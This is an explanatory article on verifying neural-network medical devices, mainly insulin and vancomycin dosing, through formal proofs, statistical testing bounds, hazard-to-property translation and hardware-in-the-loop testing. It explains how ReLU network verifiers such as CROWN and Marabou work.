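# Formal verification and hardware-in-the-loop testing of machine-learning medical devices before clinical use

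## What must be shown before a learned medical device is used on patients

Some medical devices contain a component trained on data, such as a neural network that sets a drug dose or reads a scan. Besides trying such a device on examples, developers can gather evidence about it in two ways before any patient depends on it. *Formal verification* means proving, by mathematics or exhaustive computation, that a stated property holds for every input in a defined range, called the *input domain*. A *property* is a precise statement about the system's inputs and outputs that is either true or false, such as "the dose never exceeds 1.5 units". In a *hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) test*, real device hardware treats a simulated patient in real time.

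Other industries have relied on proof for decades. Before writing the code that runs the driverless trains on Line 14 of the Paris Métro, engineers proved its logic, according to *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). Some writers of this white paper on medical-device software work for verification companies. Learned components are harder to verify this way, as the example of an insulin pump shows.

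People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it as a drug. Too little leaves glucose high, which damages the body over years, while too much can push glucose dangerously low within hours. Suppose a neural network sets the dose. Every five minutes, a sensor under the skin measures glucose, the network computes a dose, and a pump delivers it. The network makes 288 dosing decisions a day without a person approving each one.

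A *closed-loop* device measures the patient, changes the treatment, and measures again without waiting for a person. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates these devices, and its *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) includes automatic insulin delivery and ventilators that adjust oxygen among its examples. A wrong dose changes the patient, so it also changes the device's next measurement.

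The insulin network has a real counterpart. In *Neural Networks for on-chip Model Predictive Control*, Castillo, Pryor and colleagues (2025) trained networks to copy the University of Virginia's insulin algorithm. Every five minutes, the original algorithm predicts the patient's glucose from a set of equations, searches for the best sequence of doses within fixed limits, and delivers only the first dose. The search may need 110 kB or more of working memory, which is a lot for a pump. The network needs about 1 kB of working memory and about 41 kB of storage, and it runs 180 times as fast. Regulators cleared two networks from this work for clinical testing, the first time they had done so for networks that dose insulin in people directly.

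### What the network computes

The network's input is a short list of numbers. In the Virginia system there are eight: five that describe glucose and insulin in the body, an estimate of disturbances such as meals, the speed at which glucose is changing, and the insulin still active from earlier doses. Each unit of the network multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results together with a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive or zero if it is not. This last step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

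ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A unit might compute max(0, 0.01 × glucose − 0.5 × active insulin − 0.6), with weights invented here for illustration. At a glucose of 180 mg/dL with 2 units of insulin active, the sum is 0.2 and the unit outputs 0.2. At 120 mg/dL with the same active insulin, the sum is −0.4 and the unit outputs 0. A row of units forms a layer, whose outputs feed the next layer, and a *ReLU network* consists of such layers. The Virginia network has 24 layers of 16 units each. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are close to the original algorithm's doses on a large set of examples.

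The original search obeys explicit limits, including a maximum insulin rate and a cap on how far the rate may change in one step. The copy is trained to minimise the average squared difference between its doses and those of the search, and a small average difference does not guarantee that every dose stays within the limits. Castillo and colleagues point out that industry and regulators came to trust the search programs because mathematicians could prove that their answers lie within a stated tolerance of the ideal one, and that networks need a comparable result.

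The average error can be far smaller than the worst one, as their own data show. They tested one of their datasets as a simple look-up table for doses. The average discrepancy from the original algorithm was about 7 on the paper's scale, and the largest was 303. A dataset almost twice the size, with extra examples where the dose changes quickly, reduced the largest discrepancy to about 6.5.

### Built as specified, and right for the use

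Device engineers distinguish verification from validation. In *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, a set of FDA training slides, Joseph Tartal defines verification as "I made the device correctly" and validation as "I made the correct device". If the specification for the insulin network sets a ceiling of 1.5 units per dose, verification means showing that no dose exceeds it. Validation means showing that the device suits the people who will wear it. A network that never exceeds the ceiling could still fail validation, because 1.5 units every five minutes may be far too much for a small child.

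The vocabulary is confusing because "formal verification" is only one way to verify. The FDA's 2002 guidance on software validation also counts ordinary testing, code inspection and several sorts of analysis as verification. People who build simulated patients apply the words "verification" and "validation" to their equations. *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* (Parvinian, Pathmanathan and colleagues, 2019) explains that verification in this field means checking that the equations are solved correctly, while validation means checking that they are the right equations to solve.

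### How much a test suite can support

A *test suite* is a finite set of inputs that a computer runs automatically, comparing the outputs with what the specification expects. Suppose the insulin network passes every test in a suite of n. If it fails on a fraction p of all situations, and the tests are independent draws from those situations, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

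p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a device's true failure rate were above 3/n, a series of n independent tests would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this formula for small trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect, and they warn against concluding from such a trial that a treatment is harmless. The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use in drug safety, where it is called the "rule of 3".

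With 3,000 passed tests, the bound is 0.1% per decision. At 288 decisions a day, the evidence is compatible with a failure about every three and a half days. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA's Butler and Finelli, uses the formula 1 − (1 − p)^(number of inputs) to convert the probability of failure per input into a probability of failure over time. At the 0.1% bound, this formula gives a 25% chance of at least one failure on any single day.

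A stricter target would be one failure in ten years of wear. Ten years contain about 1.05 million decisions, so the bound requires roughly 3.2 million independent tests without a failure, drawn from the conditions of real use. That is still a modest target for a product, because 10,000 wearers would together have about 1,000 failures a year, though a failure need not cause an injury.

Butler and Finelli concluded in 1993 that testing could not establish the reliability that aircraft controls and similar systems need. Showing a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission would take about 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. They allowed an exception in principle for systems that make decisions rarely and that testers can run much faster than real time. The insulin network fits this exception rather well. At a tenth of a second per test, 3.2 million tests take under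 four days. Castillo and colleagues collected far more, about 1.3 billion decisions from 4.5 million simulated days of treatment.

Running that many tests is feasible, at least for the network alone, but the tests must meet conditions that are harder to satisfy. They must be independent, and the 1.3 billion decisions came from 100 virtual patients, with each decision only five minutes after the last. When Castillo and colleagues removed near-duplicates, between 12 and 140 million states remained, depending on how similar two states had to be to count as duplicates. In the last 50 simulations, 76% to 98% of the new states were near-repeats of earlier ones. The tests must also come from real use, but the data will never include an event that the simulator cannot produce, however long it runs. The Virginia team judged their network by its agreement with the original algorithm, so any mistake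 the network copied from the original would count as correct.

A well-designed test suite may not be meant to imitate real use. Castillo and colleagues recommend testing on a finer grid of states than the network saw in training, so that many tests fall between training examples. This is a good way to find errors, but a grid puts at least as many tests on rare states as on common ones, so the rule of 3 cannot turn its results into failures per day. To estimate that rate, testers need what the FDA guidance calls statistical testing, which uses random inputs that follow a profile of expected use.

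Testing every combination of inputs is also impractical. Even if each of the eight inputs could take only 100 values, there would be 10^16 combinations, and a computer running a million tests a second would need more than 300 years. The FDA guidance says that when a test run finds no errors, "it may mean the testing was superficial".

Pryor and colleagues tried a still smaller insulin network, of 11 Kb, on six adults for a week, a pilot covered in the 2026 review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*. In a retrospective analysis, the network's small automatic doses matched the original algorithm's exactly when glucose was below 70 mg/dL, which is reassuring because extra insulin is most dangerous then. Overall, 99% of these doses were within 0.0317 units of the original algorithm's. The remaining 1% would be nearly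 three doses a day if the pump doses at every step, and the 99% figure does not show how far those doses differed.

### Three kinds of claim

Tests, proofs and bench measurements support claims of different kinds, and it helps to write each claim out in full.

| Evidence | Kind of claim | Example for the insulin network | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite | True of the cases sampled | "In 3,000 sampled situations the network proposed no dose above 1.5 units." | How the testers chose the cases |
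| Proof | True of every input in the domain, given the model | "For every glucose value from 40 to 400 mg/dL, and every permitted value of the other inputs, the network's dose is at most 1.5 units." | The domain, and the match between the mathematical model and the device |
| Measurement | Observed on the real device | "In 30 days on the bench the pump never delivered more than 1.5 units in five minutes." | The conditions on the bench |

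A proof shows that a property holds for every input in the domain. The program that attempts the proof, a *verifier*, can also return a *counterexample*, a specific input for which the property fails, or reach the time limit without an answer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), scores all these outcomes and deducts fifteen times as many points for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one.

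A proof about a network holds only for the model it assumes. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, as Ladner and colleagues note, while the network runs on a chip that rounds. These methods also analyse the network by itself, without the patient's response to the drug. That gap partly motivated *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a network that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. Nor does a proof that the network respects a ceiling show that the ceiling is correct. Even Malhotra and colleagues, who have a commercial interest in proof, present it as an addition to testing and call it only as meaningful as the requirements and model behind it.

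Simulation can account for the patient by using a *patient model*, a set of equations or a physical rig that imitates how the body responds to treatment. In an *in-silico test*, software simulates both the device's algorithm and the patient, so it is easy to test thousands of meals and illnesses. A hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) test replaces some or all of the simulated device with real hardware, and converters carry signals between that hardware and the patient model.

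A HIL test includes the physical device, with its actual electronics, timing and installed software, which a proof about the network's equations does not cover. Because it runs in real time, it cannot test large numbers of decisions. Testing 3.2 million decisions at five minutes each would take 30 years on one bench. Both kinds of simulation are also only as good as the patient model. Parvinian and colleagues at the FDA found that researchers who adapted existing models of the circulation to test new controllers rarely checked whether the adapted version still behaved like a patient.

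Proof and HIL testing do not replace clinical trials, which show developers what the treatment does in real people living ordinary days. Trials can miss things too. The first trial of a neural-network insulin controller, reported in the University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024), followed 15 adults at a hotel for 20 hours on the network and 20 hours on the existing algorithm. The network kept their glucose in the target range 86% of the time, against 87% for the algorithm. This is good evidence that the network can control glucose, but almost no evidence about rare harms. Although the network made about 3,600 dosing decisions, only the 15 people count as independent observations. By Carter and Woolson's formula, a harm that none of the 15 suffered could still affect up to 18% of those who use the device for the same length of time.

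## Turning a clinical hazard into a property that can be checked

A verifier checks statements about the numbers that enter and leave a network, so engineers must translate a hazard to a patient, such as an overdose, into a statement of that kind. The translation takes several steps, and a mistake at any of them can lead to a valid proof of the wrong property.

### From an overdose to a formula

In *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) started with the accidents through which an insulin pump can harm patients: seizure, loss of consciousness or death from low glucose, and tissue damage from high glucose. For each accident they named a *hazard*, a state of the system that can lead to it. For low glucose, the hazard is that the pump infuses too much insulin.

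They then picked quantities that the device can observe: glucose, the insulin still active in the body, and how fast each is changing. They combined ranges of these quantities with each action the controller can take (increase, decrease, stop or maintain insulin delivery) and marked the combinations that could lead to a hazard. Each marked combination became a rule. One of the twelve rules forbids an increase in insulin when glucose is below its target and falling while active insulin is above a threshold and rising. Software can list the combinations, but clinicians have to help identify the accidents and hazards.

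Zhou and colleagues used their rules to monitor a running pump. For a proof about the insulin network, the route could look like this, with an example invented for illustration:

| Step | Example | Who can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The pump delivers too much insulin and glucose falls dangerously low | Clinicians |
| Requirement on the device | The pump gives no insulin while the patient's glucose is below 70 mg/dL | Clinicians and device engineers |
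| Requirement on the network | The network proposes a dose of zero when its glucose input is below 70 mg/dL | Engineers who know the whole device |
| Formula | For every input x in the domain, if glucose(x) < 70 then dose(x) = 0 | Verification engineers |
| Input domain | Glucose from 40 to 400 mg/dL, and a stated range for every other input | Clinicians, with patient data |
| Threshold | 70 mg/dL | Clinicians |

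The second and third rows differ in that the device requirement concerns the patient's glucose and the network requirement concerns the sensor's reading. If the sensor reports 110 when the true value is 60, the network can satisfy the formula and still deliver insulin. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), a hazard analysis of a learned insulin-dosing program, lists 17 unsafe control actions. They include too large a dose from the program, a pump that delivers at the wrong time, and a sensor that gives the program misleading readings. A property of the network can rule out only the first of these.

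A formula can also cover only part of the clinical requirement. If engineers translate "no overdose" into "no dose above 1.5 units", a network that doses every five minutes can obey the limit and still deliver 18 units in an hour. The formula has to account for the drug already in the body.

*Vancomycert* has a neat way to do this for the antibiotic vancomycin. The requirement on the patient is that the drug's concentration in the blood never exceeds a limit, C_safe. A simple patient model, which treats the body as one well-mixed volume, predicts that a dose D raises the concentration by at most K × D. The factor K depends on how fast the patient absorbs and eliminates the drug and on the volume it spreads through. If the concentration is c when the network proposes the dose f(c), the property is:

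c + K × f(c) ≤ C_safe, for every c from 0 to C_safe

To use made-up numbers, if the limit is 20 mg/L and K is 0.01 mg/L per milligram, a patient at 12 mg/L may receive at most 800 mg. A separate proof extends this one-dose condition to any number of doses. Because K is fixed for each patient, the formula only multiplies the network's output by a constant, which verifiers can handle. The patient model is less accurate than existing models with several compartments, but the researchers chose it partly to keep the proof manageable.

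The input domain is defined in clinical units: age 18 to 89, weight 50 to 100 kg, temperature 36.5 to 40 °C, and 7,500 to 20,000 white blood cells per microlitre. The proof, even if sound, does not apply to a patient who weighs 45 kg or one whose white cell count is 6,000 per microlitre, because both are outside this domain.

Networks rarely receive inputs in clinical units, because developers usually rescale them first. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, point out that this rescaling happens outside the network, so the property file need not mention it. Suppose a property covers glucose below 70 mg/dL, and its writer assumes that 40 to 400 mg/dL is rescaled to 0 to 1, so that 70 becomes 0.083. If the device actually maps 0 to 400 onto 0 to 1, then 0.083 means 33 mg/dL. The verifier would check the network only for glucose below 33, which a sensor with a lower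 limit of 40 never reports, so the result would not cover any input the device can receive. Vehicle, the specification language behind *Vancomycert*, reduces this risk by letting engineers write the property in clinical units and include the rescaling in what the verifier checks.

### An accurate predictor that failed every property

Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, took this approach at the University of Virginia for a network that predicts glucose. In many insulin systems one algorithm forecasts glucose and another chooses the dose, so a bad forecast can cause an overdose.

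The researchers generated their data with Simglucose, an open-source version of the Virginia patient simulator. They simulated 30 virtual patients (ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults) for 40 days, with random meals and a reading every five minutes. They removed ten patients whose simulations produced impossible negative glucose values. The network had 36 inputs, with twelve readings each of glucose, insulin and meals covering one hour. Its layers had 8, 8 and 6 units, and the last six predicted glucose at five-minute steps over the next half hour.

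The first requirement was accuracy. The researchers held back 20% of the data and computed the root-mean-square error, which means squaring the errors, averaging them and taking the square root. It was 3.03 mg/dL, far inside their limit of 12. They then wrote eight requirements based on physiology, including these:

- Glucose changes no faster than physiological norms allow.
- Meals raise glucose.
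- Insulin lowers glucose.
- Insulin acts after a delay.
- Exercise lowers glucose.

Exercise could not be written as a formula because the simulated data contained none and the network had no input for it. This omission limits every other result. If a person cycles home after lunch, the network's forecasts cannot account for the ride, and no proof over its 36 inputs can reveal the problem. Developers can either add an exercise input and collect data for it or state that the evidence excludes exercise.

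For the other seven, the researchers set the input ranges to the smallest and largest values in the dataset and took thresholds from the literature. The verifier found violations of all seven requirements.

The formulas are partly to blame. The one for delayed insulin action holds only if, after a dose, predicted glucose stays outside the range of 70 to 180 for the first five steps and is inside it at the sixth. A perfect predictor would violate this for any patient who starts at 120 and stays near it. The same formula is also given for a different requirement, about when insulin in the blood peaks. Another formula is meant to express that glucose changes after a large dose, but with a positive threshold it holds only if glucose rises. These mistakes are easy to make, and a clinician reading the formulas in plain words would probably catch them.

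The researchers next narrowed the ranges and adjusted the thresholds by trial and error. They also tried a larger network, with 128 and 64 units in its first two layers, and one of the checks on it took the verifier 16 days. Their reported results are below, where "final prediction" means the one 30 minutes ahead.

| Narrowed property | Glucose over the past hour (mg/dL) | Small network | Larger network |
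|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose changes by at most 20 per step | 130–180 | Held | Held |
| Glucose changes by at most 20 per step | 109–180 | Held | Held |
| After insulin of 5 in the first step, final prediction is at most 230 | 212–230 | Failed | Held |
| After insulin of 5 in the last step, final prediction is at most 230 | 211–220 | Held | Held |
| After insulin of 5 in the last step, final prediction is below 220 | 212–222 | Held | Failed |
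| After a meal of 20 in the last step, final prediction is above 210 | Exactly 180 | Failed | Held |
| After a meal of 20 in the last step, final prediction is above 200 | Exactly 180 | Held | Held |
| After a meal of 20 in the last step, final prediction is above 200 | 180–183 | Failed | Held |

Some of these successes are much weaker than "proved" suggests. In the seventh row, glucose is exactly 180 throughout, insulin is constant, and the only meal has a fixed size. The domain therefore contains a single input, so the proof shows no more than one test would. Widening the glucose range by 3 mg/dL made the property fail for the small network.

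The property in the fourth row holds if glucose that starts between 211 and 220 ends at or below 230. A network that predicted a rise from 211 to 230 after a dose of insulin would pass, although the original requirement was that insulin lowers glucose. The first two rows limit the change to 20 mg/dL per step, which is stricter than the 40 that the researchers began with, but their domain goes no lower than 109, so it leaves out all the low readings at which an overdose shows.

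Bagheri and colleagues concluded that high precision does not establish correctness, and their data show why. Only 0.11% of the samples had low glucose and 0.14% had high glucose. If the test data had the same mix, the network could have been wrong by 91 mg/dL on a typical low reading and still had an overall error of 3.03, as long as it was nearly perfect elsewhere. Such an extreme split is unlikely, but the accuracy figure does not exclude it.

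A network can also be accurate without learning anything useful. The limit of 12 mg/dL came from *Robust Data-Driven Control of Artificial Pancreas Systems using Neural Networks*, by Dutta, Kushner and Sankaranarayanan. When they tried to forecast only five minutes ahead, they got accurate models that just repeated the latest reading and so carried no information about what a dose would do.

### Who sets the thresholds

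The obvious objection to the Virginia results is that a proof means less if the researchers could keep changing the property until it was true. Bagheri and colleagues acknowledge that they chose thresholds by "try and test", and they write that the choice needs physicians and other experts.

Despite this objection, a proof of a tuned property remains true however many versions came before it, whereas trying many cut-offs in a statistical analysis raises the chance of a fluke. But tuning removes the reason to care about the property, because the number 230 now reflects what this network can manage rather than what a patient needs. A regulator who sees only the final formula cannot tell whether the number was chosen to suit the network or the patient.

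Tuning a property is a legitimate way to explore where it holds, and developers can usefully publish the largest domain they find. To support a safety claim, though, they should record the threshold and its clinical source before they first run the verifier, and record the reason for any later change.

Developers can also keep the property fixed and change the network, so the final proof still covers the original property. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) describes training with a penalty for violating the property and increasing the penalty until the network passes the check.

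Thresholds can also come from data, as long as the data concern harm. Zhou and colleagues deliberately introduced faults into simulated insulin controllers, 882 for each patient scenario, and looked for glucose traces that ended in a hazard. For each patient, an optimiser then set each threshold as close as possible to the boundary of those traces. The thresholds are therefore fitted to the patient's hazardous traces, not to the network under examination. They are still limited by the simulation, which covered twelve hours without meals or exercise.

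### Checking a learned model against known biology

Several of the Virginia formulas compared a forecast with a fixed number, whatever the patient's glucose was beforehand. *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics* (Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton, 2020) had already used a better form, which compares the network's predictions at different insulin doses. It requires that, all else equal, more insulin never raises the predicted glucose. A model that obeys known physiology in this way is called *conformant*.

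They trained networks on sensor and pump records from a clinical trial, with about 38 days of data per person. Each network took seven glucose readings and seven insulin doses from the past 30 minutes and predicted glucose an hour ahead. To check one, the researchers put two copies of it side by side. Both copies received the same inputs, except that one insulin dose was larger in the second copy by an amount e of up to 0.1 units. A solver then computed the largest possible difference between the two outputs. If F is the network and x its inputs, the property for the dose in position j is:

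F(x with dose j increased by e) − F(x) ≤ 0, for every x in the domain and every e from 0 to 0.1

If the largest difference is zero or less, the property holds everywhere in the domain. The check covered each of the seven doses. The domain allowed glucose from 40 to 400 mg/dL, changing by at most 25 mg/dL between readings. The dose under test could be up to 5 units and the others up to 0.1 units.

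An ordinary network failed the check, and so did one whose first layer kept glucose and insulin separate to imitate the body. In the worst cases, an extra 0.1 units of insulin raised the glucose forecast by about 25 mg/dL. A controller that relied on such a forecast could respond to low glucose by giving more insulin.

Kushner and colleagues trace the error to people taking large doses of insulin just before meals that then raise their glucose. The network's inputs include the dose but not the meal, so it can learn that insulin raises glucose. The two networks failed even though the researchers had discarded data in which a meal fell between the inputs and the predicted reading.

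The third network kept insulin and glucose apart in the same way and added limits on the signs of its weights. Along every path from an insulin input to the output, the product of the weights had to be zero or negative. A ReLU unit never lowers its output when its input rises, so extra insulin can only lower the forecast or leave it unchanged. During training, the researchers reset to zero any weight that broke this rule. The solver confirmed that the property held. The typical error was 46 mg/dL, compared with 46 and 47 for the two networks that failed the check and 56 for simply repeating the latest reading.

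The solver's first counterexample had glucose zigzagging between 176 and 151 mg/dL, which patients' records rarely show. A developer might dismiss the result on those grounds, so the researchers repeated the check with 10,800 glucose traces from real patients and found nearly the same violations. In one trace, glucose fell from 81 to 43 mg/dL, and an extra 0.1 units raised the forecast from 181 to 208.

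The last step in that real trace is a drop from 72 to 43 mg/dL in five minutes. The first domain was meant to include everything physiologically possible, but it allowed a drop of only 25 mg/dL in that time, so it excluded this 29 mg/dL drop. The drop may have been a sensor error, but the device would still have received the reading.

Violations were also smaller when the domain was restricted to high glucose, and larger when it was restricted to normal or low glucose. The training data were similarly skewed toward high glucose, with 48% of readings in the high range and only 6% in the low range. A developer who restricted the proof to high glucose would get the most favorable result but leave out the patients whom extra insulin could kill.

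Checks that compare two runs of a network do not require especially heavy computation. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) shows how to express them with small auxiliary networks that existing verifiers can process. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), checking that an output never falls as an input rises takes exactly as much computation as checking robustness, meaning that small input changes do not change the output by more than a stated amount. The same solvers therefore work for both.

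A network that ignores insulin altogether still satisfies this property, because it never predicts that insulin will raise glucose. Developers therefore need a second property that sets a minimum size for insulin's effect, and that minimum has to come from physiology. *Guaranteed Conformance of Neurosymbolic Models to Natural Constraints* (2022) takes a broader approach, using a wrapper that keeps a network's predictions close to those of a trusted scientific model, such as a diabetes simulator. The wrapper adds prediction error only up to a proven limit, but it also carries any mistakes in the trusted model over to the network's predictions.

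Recent work suggests that wrong-way predictions are still common. Zhang, Que and Wang (2026), in *PMB-NN*, trained several forecasters on records from 25 people who used automated insulin pumps. They then added a correction dose of insulin to the inputs when glucose was high, and counted how often the forecast fell or stayed the same. The median share of these cases was 41% for a transformer, 11% for a GRU and 1% for an LSTM (the last two are recurrent networks, which process a series step by step). Yet the GRU had the lowest median error of any model at 30 and 60 minutes on the data that included background insulin.

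Zhang and colleagues trained their own network to agree with a simple physiological model as well as with the data, and it reached 85%. Its forecasts mostly moved in the right direction, but the effect was small, with two extra units lowering the 60-minute forecast by a median of 3.9 mg/dL. These figures come from tests on sampled inputs, not from proofs.

The problem also occurs outside diabetes. Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, trained a set of decision trees on 435 patients from a British bladder-cancer trial to predict whether the cancer would return. They worsened one feature of each patient at a time and checked whether the predicted risk fell. It fell in 74% of cases when they raised the tumour's stage, and in 90% when they worsened carcinoma in situ, another sign of more serious disease. Neither the usual accuracy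 score nor the calibration check revealed the problem.

The fix was a constraint that kept the predicted risk from falling when any of seven features got worse. Published guidelines determined which direction counted as worse for each feature. The accuracy score barely changed, from 0.718 to 0.723 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The guideline direction may not be right for this model. The unconstrained model had learned a real pattern, since 45% of patients at the mildest stage in the trial relapsed, against 28% at the next stage. This is probably because doctors treated the more serious cancers more aggressively. Abbas and colleagues argue that a pattern created by treatment habits will not hold in a clinic with different habits. Their argument is persuasive for a model that will influence treatment, but less so for one that only forecasts relapse under unchanged care.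 The constraint also reduced stage to 17th in importance out of 18 features instead of teaching the model that stage raises risk, much like a glucose predictor that passes its check by ignoring insulin.

### When no formula captures the requirement

The natural requirement for a network that reads scans is "detect every tumour". As a formula, it would begin "for every image that contains a tumour", but nobody can write that condition as a constraint on pixel values, which is why the network is needed. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) contrasts ordinary software, where requirements such as "the program eventually stops" are natural to state, with networks, for which it may be unclear what correctness means at all.

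Researchers usually substitute robustness. They take a particular scan x, allow every pixel to change by up to a small amount ε, and require the same answer for all the resulting images:

if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, then f(x′) = f(x)

Robustness needs no definition of a tumour, so it applies to any network that sorts images into classes. Alberti and colleagues describe functional requirements for images as often impractical, if not impossible, which explains why research has centred on robustness. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that even the most accurate networks can lack it, so that a slight change to an image changes the answer.

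A robust answer can still be wrong. A network that reports "no tumour" for every scan is perfectly robust. If a network misses a tumour in scan x, a proof of robustness around x shows that it will also miss the tumour in every slightly altered copy that the proof covers.

The proof also covers very few inputs. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) describes the usual region as a tiny neighbourhood made by adding noise to a known image. A new patient's scan will almost never fall inside one. The paper proposes defining larger regions by the pattern of active units inside the network. These cover more inputs, but the network can still give the same wrong answer throughout a region.

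If ε is too large, robustness can conflict with the real requirement. Suppose a faint lesion is 6 grey levels brighter than the tissue around it, and ε is 8. The permitted changes then include erasing the lesion, so a robust network has to give the same answer with and without it, and will either miss the lesion or raise a false alarm on the healthy scan. Someone who can read scans should therefore help choose ε, by confirming that no permitted change would alter the diagnosis.

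The requirement itself has to become a statistical claim that developers test on scans with a known diagnosis. If the network finds the tumour in all of 300 independent scans that contain one, the rule of 3 bounds its miss rate at about 1% for patients like those. A verifier can then show how many of the 300 answers also stay the same under every change up to ε. Developers should report this figure together with the miss rate, because it measures only the stability of the answers.

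Parts of the device may still allow a true functional proof. If the software then combines the lesion's measured size with the patient's age in a risk score, "a larger lesion never lowers the score" is a property like the one for insulin, and a verifier can check it for every size and age in the domain.

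## Proving a property of the neural network by itself

Engineers give a verifier the network, the formula and the input domain. The domain contains too many inputs to try one by one, so the verifier analyzes ranges of inputs at once. A person can do this by hand for a network with two neurons (the usual term for a network's units).

### A proof and a counterexample by hand

Let x be a single sensor reading, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let the dose be:

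y = ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x)

This would be a bad dosing rule because it gives the most drug at the two extremes, but the arithmetic is easy. The property to prove is the ceiling from the insulin example, that y is at most 1.5.

The simplest method, *interval bounds*, carries the range of x through the network one step at a time. If x lies between 0 and 1, then 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. The same holds for the other neuron, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. Because 2 is above 1.5, the method cannot prove the property, but it has not found a dose above 1.5 either, so the result is "unknown".

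The bound is loose because it allows both neurons to output 1 at the same time, although the first does so only at x = 1 and the second only at x = 0. Splitting the domain at x = 0.5 fixes this. From 0 to 0.5, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs at most 1. From 0.5 to 1, the second outputs 0 and the first outputs at most 1. So y is at most 1 on the whole domain, which proves the property.

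Now suppose training leaves a flaw in the network, in the form of three extra neurons that add this to the dose:

2000 × [ReLU(x − 0.700) − 2 × ReLU(x − 0.701) + ReLU(x − 0.702)]

Below 0.700 all three neurons output 0. Between 0.700 and 0.701 the extra dose climbs from 0 to 2. It falls back to 0 at 0.702 and stays there because the three terms cancel. The dose exceeds 1.5 on a strip of the domain about 0.0009 wide. The chance that 100 uniform random tests all miss the strip is (1 − 0.0009)^100, or about 91%.

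About 3,300 random tests would have a 95% chance of hitting the strip, and running them takes little compute. But this network has only one input. If an overdose required three inputs to fall in strips this narrow at the same time, testers would need about 4 billion random tests for the same chance.

Interval bounds do badly here too, because they give a maximum dose of 1,198. A verifier can do better by using the shape of the network. Each neuron switches on or off at one value of x, and between those values y is a straight line. A straight line is highest at one of its ends, so splitting the domain at the four switching points leaves only six doses to compute:

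| x | 0 | 0.5 | 0.700 | 0.701 | 0.702 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 2.402 | 0.404 | 1 |

The input x = 0.701 is a counterexample, and anyone can confirm it by running the network once.

### How verifiers avoid listing every case

A network with hundreds of neurons has far too many switching points to list, so verifiers look for tighter bounds that make most of the splits unnecessary. Interval bounds discard the connection between each neuron and x, and *linear relaxation* keeps it. If the input z of a neuron can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, its output never rises above the straight line that joins its two end values:

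ReLU(z) ≤ u × (z − l) / (u − l)

In the two-neuron network, l is −1 and u is 1 for both neurons. By the formula, the first neuron outputs at most x and the second at most 1 − x. Adding these bounds gives y ≤ 1, which proves the property on the whole domain without splitting it. CROWN and DeepPoly, two widely used methods, propagate linear bounds like these through every layer of a network.

When a neuron's output is subtracted, the verifier needs a line that stays below the ReLU. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 works. For the middle neuron of the spike, a slope of 0 gives an upper bound of 1,197 on the dose, while the best slope, about 0.3, gives 839. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically.

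A bound of 839 is still useless against a limit of 1.5, so the verifier has to split. *Branch and bound* alternates between bounding and splitting. On the network with the spike, it could go like this:

1. Split on the neuron that switches at 0.700. Below that value the bound is 1, so this branch needs no more work.
2. Split the rest on the neuron that switches at 0.702. Above that value the spike's three terms cancel and the bound is again 1.
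3. Only the strip from 0.700 to 0.702 remains, where the bound is 2.404. Running the network at the middle of the strip gives 2.402, which is a counterexample.

When a network has more inputs, a verifier can split either the input ranges or the neurons. PyRAT, a French verifier, splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks, according to Ladner and colleagues. Graphics processors (GPUs) suit this work because they can compute bounds for many branches at once.

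*Constraint solving* searches for a counterexample, an input x that gives y > 1.5. The solver treats each neuron as either off or on, so the five neurons of the flawed network give 2^5 = 32 combinations. Within each combination the problem is linear, so standard methods can solve it. Reluplex adapted the simplex method for linear problems to ReLU neurons. *Vancomycert* describes it as one of the first tools that could answer such questions exactly. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, verified the vancomycin network.

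Solvers save time by learning from contradictions. In the flawed network, the first neuron is off only if x is at most 0.5, and the first neuron of the spike is on only if x is at least 0.700. Once the solver finds that these two cases conflict, it can skip all eight combinations that contain both. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the 2026 competition, learns this way during its search.

### What each verdict means

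Verifiers often report results in constraint-solving terms rather than as "pass" or "fail". The property file describes a violation, so "unsat" means no violation exists.

| Verdict | Usual label | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | unsat | No input in the domain violates the property |
| Counterexample | sat | The property is false, and here is an input that shows it |
| Unknown | unknown | Nothing, because the bounds were too loose to decide |
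| Timeout | timeout | Nothing, because the search ran out of time |

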